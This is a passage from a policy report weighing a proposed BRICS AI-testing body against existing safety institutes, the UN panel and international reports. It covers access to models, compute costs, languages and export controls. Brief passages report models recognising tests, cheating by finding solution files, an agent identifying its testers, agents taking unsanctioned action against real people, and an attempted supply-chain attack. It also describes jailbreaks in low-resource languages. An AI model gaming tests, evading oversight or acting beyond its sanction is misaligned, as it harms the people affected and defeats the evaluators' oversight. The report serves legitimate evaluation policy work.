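One source of difference is judgement, because people can reasonably disagree about what an ambiguous request meant and therefore about whether the agent handled it safely. Another is translation. The agents used simulated tools written in code, and the institutes had to discuss which parts to translate, since programmers in many countries leave some code in English. One of the two marking models officially supported only English, yet it marked answers in all nine languages. The human checkers could see the AI models' marks while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree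 and made the marking models look more reliable than they were.

Technical settings also affect results. In the cybersecurity half, the institutes separately examined how changes to the instructions and bugs in the agents' virtual machines had affected the tests. In its guide, NAAIMES adds that two companies hosting the same model may run it with different limits or in a compressed form, and that even identical settings do not guarantee identical answers. Two institutes can therefore both test a model honestly and still get different results, which is a good reason to publish the settings along with the score.

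Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list no joint exercise by the whole network after the third. Pairs of members have continued to run joint tests. In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, their test of whether agents leak data when they use tools.

The UK and the United States tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings on 23 July, a week after its release. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards. Because of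 how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a small selection of tests, so their estimate of its overall ability is less certain than for other models.

### What limits the institutes

The institutes know most about the models of companies that cooperate with them. AISI's December report covers OpenAI's models alone, and the institute says only that it expects to test other companies' frontier models in future. A developer that dislikes the findings could offer less access next time, so the testers have a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks them to be. AISI argues that cooperation lets it help developers improve their security. Cooperation also produces better tests, since an outsider with an ordinary account could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch or without its safeguards.

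Institutes do not need the developer's consent to test open-weight models, which are becoming more important. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and it can't stop a company from releasing a model. The network can't either, as it has no legal authority over developers. The EU's AI Office is unusual among the members because it also enforces the EU's AI Act, but that power doesn't extend to its partners. Ramaphosa's comparison with aviation therefore fits the institutes poorly. They resemble a laboratory that tests aircraft parts at the manufacturer's invitation and tells the government what it found. The members have never claimed a larger role for the network,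 and their guide is meant to help governments and businesses decide for themselves which systems to adopt.

Members also differ greatly in what they can do. Adan and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by annotating results and progressed to designing tasks, but the record does not show it running a model. For the third exercise, it wrote ten of the fraud tasks, built the tools for them and translated material into Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the report.

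Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give a country control over it. They worked from documents, and they accept that the division of work does not prove Kenya was unable to run the tests alone. The distinction still matters for South Africa, because a country can supply languages, local knowledge and even the questions, yet depend on somebody else's computers and contracts to get an answer. So far, the network has responded with advice on testing with limited resources. The French institute, for instance, recommends working out which decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests to see whether heavier ones are worthwhile.

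Some of the hardest problems in testing come from the models themselves. The UN panel noted that some models can recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, running in an isolated part of its research platform, had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite AISI's precautions. The agent also reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Models also cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

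The institutes read the records of what the model did rather than trust the score. The guide recommends cutting off internet access where a test does not need it, using other AI models to search long records for cheating, and reporting any sign that the model knew it was being tested. Reading the records can detect this awareness if the model writes down its suspicions, but NAAIMES concedes that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, and that nobody yet has a settled way to measure unstated awareness.

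Tests can also affect people outside the laboratory. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI disclosed the incident and described the security changes it had made by 1 October. Later that month it published an analysis of why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. If an institute with AISI's experience can lose control of a test, a new one should expect to spend a lot on containment before it tests anything dangerous.

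### What a second network could share

A BRICS network that tested models could use existing tools and guidance. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and so are parts of the research systems behind its evaluations. Another option the guide recommends is Singapore's Moonshot, a testing tool unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name. The guide is public and addresses testers both inside and outside the institutes' network. If both networks used the same tools and settings, it would also be possible to compare their results.

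The more expensive parts are harder to share. A new network would need its own specialists, computing power and secure facilities, and probably its own difficult tests, because institutes keep some of theirs private. Some of this repetition would be worthwhile, because a conclusion about a model is stronger when two teams reach it using different tests, especially if their governments distrust each other. A BRICS institute would also have to negotiate its own access to models before release, since AISI's agreements with American companies cover only AISI.

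Languages are a more promising area. In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents in Farsi, Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin, but no institute from Iran, India or China took part. They did not test in Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Amharic or any of South Africa's official languages except English.

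## Which BRICS countries take part in the existing bodies

No BRICS country belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Nine of the eleven have a national among the UN panel's 40 experts, and six have nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the older assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs. South Africa has a national on the UN panel but no nominee to the Safety Report.

The UN's *Panel Members* gives each expert's nationality and, usually, workplace. AISI lists the network's members as of July 2026, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name the countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report.

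| BRICS member | National on the UN panel | Vote on the panel's appointments | In the institutes' network | Nominee to the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Teresa Ludermir | For, or did not vote | No | Yes |
| China | Haitao Song, Jian Wang | For | No | Yes |
| Egypt | Mennatallah El-Assady | For, or did not vote | No | No |
| Ethiopia | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | For, or did not vote | No | No |
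| India | Balaraman Ravindran | For, or did not vote | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | None | For, or did not vote | No | Yes |
| Iran | Hoda Heidari | For, or did not vote | No | No |
| Russia | Andrei Neznamov | For | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | None | For, or did not vote | No | Yes |
| South Africa | Vukosi Marivate | For, or did not vote | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Tuka Alhanai | For, or did not vote | No | Yes |
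| **Total** | **10 of 40 people, from 9 countries** | **None against or abstaining** | **0 of 10 members** | **6 of 29 countries** |

The UN's summary of the meeting gives the vote totals but names only the four countries that opposed the list or abstained, so some BRICS members' votes are uncertain. Russia and China voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other nine members either voted in favour or were among the 72 states that did not vote. They probably voted in favour, since all nine belong to the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, whose speaker regretted that anyone had called a vote.

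Saudi Arabia's membership of BRICS remains unconfirmed, although the South African Presidency treats it as a full member in *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India*. Leaving it out would change the counts only slightly, to nine of ten members with a national on the UN panel and five of ten with a nominee to the Safety Report.

Every BRICS member has people in at least one of the three bodies. Brazil, China, India and the UAE have people in two. Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran have people only on the UN panel, while Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have people only on the Safety Report.

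### How much of a voice these places give

Ten BRICS nationals sit on the UN panel, holding a quarter of its places. That share is high given that BRICS's eleven countries are about 6% of UN member states, but low given that they have about half the world's people. The EU's 27 countries, with roughly a twentieth of the world's people, also have ten nationals on the panel. The limit of two members per nationality explains part of the gap, because China and India can hold at most four places between them.

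Panel members also serve in a personal capacity, so having a national on the panel does not give a country a seat. Some members have built their careers abroad. El-Assady teaches at ETH Zürich in Switzerland and Heidari at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, while Tadesse, an Ethiopian, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Neznamov, by contrast, is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and chairs the Russian National AI Ethics Commission. Each counts as one national in the table, but Neznamov is plainly closer to Russian institutions than Heidari is to Iranian ones.

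Nominees to the Safety Report are closer to being representatives, because governments choose them. But they have little control over the text and give the chair "technical feedback only", as Bengio and colleagues put it. A country can also contribute without a nominee. The report's senior advisers include two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Brazil's Ludermir, who now also sits on the UN panel.

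### South Africa and the rest of Africa

Marivate, the South African on the UN panel, holds a chair in data science at the University of Pretoria. He co-founded Masakhane, a research community that builds language technology for African languages, and can bring his knowledge of that field to the panel's reports.

South Africa is absent from the Safety Report because it was not invited to Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report's advisers came from the 30 nations that were invited, together with the UN and the EU, according to the UK government's page *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to nominate anyone to the 2026 edition. The list of countries and organisations with nominees has changed a little since the summit (the OECD now has one, for example), so South Africa could still be added.

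Eight members of the UN panel are nationals of African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. They hold 20% of the places, close to Africa's share of the world's population. Only three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report are African, and only one of the network's ten members, Kenya. Ten of Africa's 54 countries have someone in at least one of the three bodies.

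Tegawendé Bissyandé, the member from Burkina Faso, welcomed the number of Africans on the panel. In a statement published by AI4D, a network of researchers working on AI for development, he called "AI governance without the Global South" incomplete and promised to press for assessments centred on life in developing countries. He is a professor in Luxembourg and helped found a research centre in Burkina Faso.

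### Do the existing bodies leave out the Global South?

"Global South" has no agreed definition, but membership of the Group of 77 and China is a reasonable stand-in. More than two thirds of the UN's member states belong to the group, including every BRICS member except Russia. By this measure, the Global South accounts for 19 of the UN panel's 40 members, 12 of the 29 countries whose nominees advise the Safety Report, and two of the ten members of the institutes' network. Those two are Kenya and Singapore, though Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world.

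The complaint is wrong about the UN panel, at least as a claim about membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its membership as including the Global South, and the numbers support this. The complaint is largely right about the network, whose institutes agree on how to test models. Excluding Singapore, Kenya is the only developing country with an institute in the network, and no BRICS country has one there.

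The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the panel's reports, is open to every government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy experts held about two weeks after the Dialogue's first session. More than one participant thought the session had given governments of the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others thought it was too abstract to have changed much.

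Taking part is also of limited use to a government without experts. António Guterres promised that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. But India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the Dialogue that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take part meaningfully, as reported in IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Other governments seem to agree. Tanner and colleagues recount that, in the consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

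### Who a BRICS body would leave out

If the proposed BRICS mechanism admitted only the eleven BRICS members, it would exclude 182 of the UN's 193 member states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and all 27 EU countries. It would also exclude every member of the institutes' network, so no government would belong to both groups and be able to pass methods or results between them.

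The BRICS mechanism would also leave out most of the Global South. Ten members of the Group of 77 belong to BRICS, but more than 120 do not, including Bangladesh, Pakistan, the Philippines and Kenya. Mexico and Türkiye, two large middle-income countries that belong to neither group, have nationals on the UN panel.

A BRICS body would draw on fewer African countries than the UN panel does. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia are the only African BRICS members, and Nigeria and Uganda are partner countries. All five already have a national on the panel. A BRICS body would therefore bring no new African country into scientific assessment, and it would lack the perspectives of Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Senegal, which the panel has. If it tested models, it could give the five countries their first share in that work.

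The partner countries would gain the most representation. Eight of the ten have nobody on the UN panel, in the network or among the Safety Report's nominees: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. All eleven members already have a role in at least one of the two scientific assessments, so if partners could not join, the argument that the mechanism would give a voice to states without one would apply mainly to testing.

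China's own project has faced the same difficulty. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, but few were African and none were Western, according to the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

### Has any BRICS country tried to join the network?

There is no public sign that a BRICS government has applied to join the network, whose membership has not changed since its launch.

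India has come closest to joining the network. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for an Indian institute that could contribute to international work on AI safety. It saw India's participation in the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit that May as a sign of political interest in such an institute. The Indian government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, to be spread across universities and other partners. A year later, according to NIST (2026), the network was due to continue its discussions at India's AI Impact Summit, but India did not become a member.

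*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article published less than three weeks after Ramaphosa's speech, calls for a national institute despite the January 2025 announcement. It warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. The institute it proposes could work with either the existing network or a BRICS one.

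BRICS members can still join American-led groups. On 15 November 2026, India and the UAE signed a declaration under Pax Silica, a US initiative on the supply chains behind AI, as reported in IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). The other eight signatories included six of the network's ten members. The declaration is mainly about chips, minerals and manufacturing, but AI security is one of its five proposed areas of work. A country willing to sign it could presumably compare testing methods with the same governments.

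### A new body or more seats in the existing ones

Representation is an obvious argument for Ramaphosa's proposal, though he did not accuse the existing bodies of excluding anyone. The best evidence for it comes from the network, in which ten governments and their institutes are writing methods that others may come to use to judge AI models. Countries with half the world's population have no part in this work. They learn the results when the testers publish them, and they have no say in which dangers or languages the testers choose. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts, held under a forum for cooperation on AI. The experts generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes, but they did not propose that BRICS should supply it.

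Kenya's supporting role in the joint tests strengthens this argument, because a country that joins the network late might also have little influence. But a BRICS network could easily divide the work the same way, with China running the models and smaller members translating the questions.

The argument against a new BRICS mechanism is that South Africa and others could get most of what they want by joining or widening existing bodies. This argument is convincing for scientific assessment. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia could put forward strong candidates for the UN panel's next term, which would start in 2029 if the General Assembly keeps the panel, and South Africa could ask to nominate an adviser to the Safety Report. Neither step requires a new organisation. India also told the Dialogue that such discussions belong at the UN, which suggests it would be reluctant to move them elsewhere.

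There is also an alternative for sharing methods. The declaration from India's February summit, which 91 countries and international organisations endorsed, refers to a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform for technical resources and best practices. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes it as still in development. The platform has far broader support than BRICS could offer, but it cannot test models.

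For testing, the cheaper option depends on whether a country could join the network. A government would need much the same technical organisation to join the network as to contribute to a BRICS laboratory, but joining would save it from paying for a second secretariat and a second set of methods. This makes membership attractive for India, Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE, as long as the present members would accept them. Given the American institute's stated aims, Russia, Iran and probably China have little prospect of entering the network, so a separate body may be their only way to test models jointly with other governments.

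South Africa falls in between. Kenya's membership shows that an African country can join, but South Africa's relations with Washington are poor, and the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Applying would take South Africa far less effort than founding a new body, and a refusal would give Ramaphosa a much stronger argument for founding one.

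## What a BRICS body could test, and with what resources

A BRICS body could test some of the world's strongest open-weight models without permission, because Chinese companies publish them. For most other leading models, it would need the company's consent, and sometimes a government's. It would also need computers and specialists, which the BRICS countries have in very unequal amounts.

### What testers learn from each kind of access

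The most basic form of access is an ordinary customer account, which lets a tester use the model with its filters and refusals in place. A tester in São Paulo or Pretoria could use one to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in isiZulu than in English, or whether a well-known trick gets it to help with fraud. An account reveals little about what the model could do without its safeguards. The company can also replace the model without notice, so someone who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different model.

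Britain's institute had far more access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the cyber safeguards off. This kind of access lets testers measure what a model can do without safeguards while the company can still delay the launch or strengthen its protections. But the model stays on the developer's computers. Testers usually see only its output, and they may be unable to retest the same version if somebody questions their result.

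With the full weights, testers have a copy that nobody can change or take away. They can repeat tests, give the same model to a second team, record its internal activity, and train it further. Further training matters for testing a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training so that the open weights would not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Testers could confirm through an ordinary account that the model is poor at hacking, but they would need the weights to find out whether a criminal could make it good at hacking with a little extra training on hacking material.

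Testing a model's weights misses the filters that a company adds to its own online service. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so a bad result comes too late to stop the release, though it can still warn the people who use the model or have to defend against it.

### Which models a BRICS body could get

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious place to start. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that openness is a matter of degree. Testers who have a model's weights may still know little about its training data, but they would know more about a Chinese open model than about any closed American one. Some American companies, including OpenAI and Google, also publish weights, but not for their best models.

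Chinese developers are likely to keep supplying model weights, but under conditions set by Beijing. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not technology already public through open releases. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Within a week the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing may also sort open models into tiers by risk, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If it does, the riskiest models, which testers most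 need to see, could stay closed.

Testing unreleased Chinese models would require consent from both the developer and Beijing. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Under the draft controls, putting such a model on a laboratory's servers in South Africa could require a licence. Letting the laboratory use it through an online interface would not, so a willing developer could give testers access while keeping the model in China. The testers would then depend on the developer as much as AISI depends on OpenAI.

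There are some signs that developers are willing to cooperate. Z.AI worked with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise specialising in AI safety, on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), also mentions a staged release of GLM-5.3. A staged release gives outsiders time to test a model before everyone can download it.

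The best American models are closed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no obvious reason to give a version without safeguards to testers who answer partly to the Chinese, Russian and Iranian governments. A company might agree to testing by a single laboratory in India or South Africa, but the other members would then have to trust results they could not check.

### What the computing would cost

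Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to what Moonshot calls the three-trillion-parameter class. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size fills about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Storing it takes at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running. A tester would more realistically use 32.

India rents out chips at a low official price. ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026) reports a public stock of more than 38,000 graphics processors, each rented at 65 rupees an hour. At that rate, running 32 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, would cost 2.08 million rupees, roughly $20,000. A full programme would cost several times more, because difficult tests of agents need many runs and getting results quickly would require running several copies of the model at once. That would still be cheap for a government. It is unclear whether India would offer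 its domestic price to an international body.

A BRICS body could download a Chinese model in a day but have no good test to run on it. Specialists need months to build a test as demanding as AISI's Zero Energy, and they are harder to find than chips.

### Testing laboratories in China

China has most of the testing capacity in BRICS, spread over several institutions. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese experts launched in Paris in February 2025. It brings existing institutions together under one name, much as the Canadian and French institutes do. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and mainly represented China in discussions abroad. An agreement with the association alone would therefore not give a BRICS body a laboratory.

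Its member institutions do the testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed lab that also builds models, published results for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and deception by the model, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. No model fell in the red zone, and none reached yellow for hacking. The February 2026 version uses harder hacking scenarios and also tests ways of reducing the risks, but it covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks. The laboratory ran its 2025 tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AISI, according to AI Frontiers.

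The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs a service closer to certification. For its 2026 round, it invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July, followed by certificates and published results, according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Because companies volunteer, the results may over-represent those that expected to do well. ChinAI had earlier compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's received regular updates. Any new body would need to keep its tests up to date, because a benchmark loses most of its value once nobody runs it on the latest models.

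Other Chinese groups also work on AI testing. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of frontier risks. It has 21 authors, most of whom also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The city of Beijing has opened a testing centre for data and AI security (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*). Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for hacking, biological and chemical risks and loss of control (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). After an update in July 2026, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

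Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of meetings at the Shanghai conference in July, found that Chinese regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content, and that companies treated safety as a matter of compliance. A BRICS body that relied on Chinese testers would have to agree with them on what counts as unsafe before it compared any scores.

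### India and the other members

India's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, has its hub in the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). More than a year later the institute's tools and frameworks were still in development, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. There appears to be no public figure for its staff or its own budget, and no published evaluation of a frontier model.

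The programme that houses the institute has more money than it can spend. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the programme in 2025–26 and later cut the estimate to 8 billion. It budgeted 10 billion for 2026–27. The six-week test described above would use about 0.02% of that, so India is not held back by a lack of money for computing.

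Companies, universities and regulators do the best-known work in Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and South Africa. Researchers at Sberbank and their partners run a benchmark of Russian-language ability called MERA, which had 21 tasks when Fenogenova and colleagues described it in 2024. Scientists at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built a test of whether models refuse harmful requests in Arabic. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) presents the test's 5,799 questions, which take account of regional sensitivities.

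Brazil's strength is in regulation. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, then lifted the order the next month after the company agreed to changes. That experience would help more with audits than with testing models. South Africa has language researchers in the Masakhane community and a group at the University of the Witwatersrand that studies how countries take part in evaluation. Both know a good deal about designing fair tests, but neither is a laboratory that tests for dangerous capabilities.

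### The science academies' statement

Scientists in these countries already have formal ties. At a forum in 2026, the national academies of eight BRICS members (Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) endorsed a joint statement on AI, as did academies from five partner countries (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam). The list includes no academy from Iran, Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

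The BRICS Science Academies (2026) suggest a "BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network" of member and partner academies. It would be a platform for shared standards, ethical guidelines, training, joint pilot projects, better data and the "benchmarking of AI tools". The academies call the network one possible mechanism and give no budget or starting date for it. They also want regulation to respect each country's circumstances.

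Most of the statement is about using AI in manufacturing, health, climate science, farming and disaster response. It doesn't mention hacking or loss of control, the dangers Ramaphosa described. So the academies offer a list of contacts and a shared interest in measurement, but they have not endorsed the kind of body South Africa wants. China has made its own offers of cooperation. Mzekandaba reports that a Chinese official told a conference in Shanghai, attended by South Africa's science minister, that shared datasets and open-source technology could make AI more accessible to developing countries.

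### Languages

Testing models in its members' languages is the easiest way for a BRICS body to do something useful. The institutes' joint test of agents left out several of the members' main languages, and independent researchers have filled only part of the gap. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2025) tested 16 models on logic, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages, including Amharic, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Sesotho. The models did much worse than in English or French, and the best open model scored only 63% as well as the best closed one, which is a problem for countries that choose open models because they are cheap.

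*IrokoBench* measures ability, but a model's safeguards can also be weaker in some languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests for *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of them in English and with 53% in isiZulu. That model is long out of date, and developers have had three years to close the gap. Academic teams tend to run such a test only once, but it is cheap to repeat. A BRICS body could run it on every important new model, in every major language of its members, and publish the scores side by side.

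An agent that uses tools may understand a request in Amharic and then misread a form or a bank message. Testing for such errors requires people who speak the language to write the tasks, not just translate them, and to mark the results, and BRICS countries have many such people.

### Harms that differ from place to place

Outsiders writing tests in English are likely to miss local harms, such as a fraud that works in Lagos but may make no sense in London, or a caste slur they have never heard. The institutes have begun to address this, since Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks in the 2025 exercise. Singapore's media regulator also ran a challenge, reported in February 2025, in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get chatbots to produce cultural stereotypes in English and their own languages. China, India and Indonesia took part, so this kind of testing is not new even within BRICS.

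Health may offer more room for original work, since the institutes' network has concentrated on general-purpose models. The BRICS Science Academies point out that member states already use AI to support tuberculosis screening and retinal imaging, and that such systems can be biased or poorly suited to local populations. A body supported by hospitals in India, Brazil and South Africa could test one screening tool on patients in all three countries, whereas developers often lack access to the patients needed for such a test. The results would matter directly to health ministries, and the testing would not require any frontier developer's agreement. But it would have little to do with the uncontrollable AI that Ramaphosa warned about when he introduced his proposal.

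### Outside tests of Chinese models

Chinese models already undergo outside tests, mostly American and British. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. When CAISI used a common trick for evading safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

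These results are useful, but CAISI is openly committed to promoting American interests, while Chinese laboratories have an interest in making Chinese models look good. A government such as Brazil's or Ethiopia's that is considering a cheap Chinese model for its hospitals or tax office might reasonably want an evaluation from a third country. India, Brazil and South Africa could provide one without waiting for a BRICS body, since anyone can download the model's weights. A joint body would let them share the cost, but with China as a member, it would have to show that it could publish unfavourable results about Chinese companies.

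A BRICS body might not have to run every test itself. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new Chinese group on AI safety standards, called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. A laboratory in one country would then accept findings from a laboratory in another instead of repeating the work. This would save money, but it would be unwise until the laboratories had separately tested the same model and reached similar results.

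### The American rule on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting time on them in another country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November limits such rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those countries include China, Russia and Iran.

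"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which puts the threshold at about 760 such chips. A test that uses 32 or even 200 chips is far below it. But the threshold applies to a whole data centre, or to several linked ones, so a BRICS tester could share a centre with Chinese companies that already exceed the limit. The rule also refers to companies, and it is unclear how American officials would treat an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Basing the body in Pretoria or New Delhi would make the question less pressing.

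Buying chips has also become harder for some members. The rule adds licence requirements for Brazil and Indonesia and for two partner countries, Malaysia and Thailand, but not for India or South Africa. American-owned users are exempt. A week after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had received instructions to suspend shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore.

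Some people the Asia Society group met in Shanghai argued that American limits on computing make AI less safe by leaving Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The argument has some merit, since a company short of chips will probably cut testing before training. But testing takes a small share of the computing that training does, and the company chooses how much to set aside for it.

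American restrictions on particular organisations may harm cooperation more than the chip threshold does. In March 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety association, to its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that the boundaries are unclear enough to deter people. A university in Cape Town with American grants might well decline to share a laboratory with the academy, even if the university's lawyers thought this was allowed.

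### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, five days before Ramaphosa spoke, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

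A thorough evaluation can look much like distillation to the company that runs the model, because in both cases one customer sends thousands of varied and difficult requests and keeps every answer. If a BRICS team did this through ordinary accounts, the company could close them, particularly if Chinese institutions paid for them. Asking the company first would be safer, but then even a test of a public product would depend on the company's consent.

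The model's answers would be sensitive too. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most experienced tester in BRICS, also trains models, so an American company would worry about letting it keep full records of a test. The company would worry most about records from a model with its safeguards off, because they might contain working attacks as well as material for training a rival. A BRICS body could store the records in one country and give the other members only the scores, but then those members could not check for cheating or marking errors. Chinese open-weight models avoid this difficulty because every member can run them and produce its own records.

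## Incident reporting, safeguards, human control and national capacity

Ramaphosa said four things should support the BRICS mechanism: mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases, meaningful human control, and investment in sovereign AI capacity. A BRICS body would rarely learn of an accident inside an AI company unless the company or a government reported it, however good the body's tests were. The European Union and California already have reporting laws, and the leading AI companies already tie their safeguards to what their models can do. BRICS cannot make laws, so its members would have to write any such duties into their own laws.

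### Who has to report incidents now

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants (RGPD, *Article 73*; Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, so it is the one that matters for a company like OpenAI. Developers who break the rules for these models risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Act sets no reporting deadline in days for these developers, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, does. The shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code allows five days for a serious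 cybersecurity breach.

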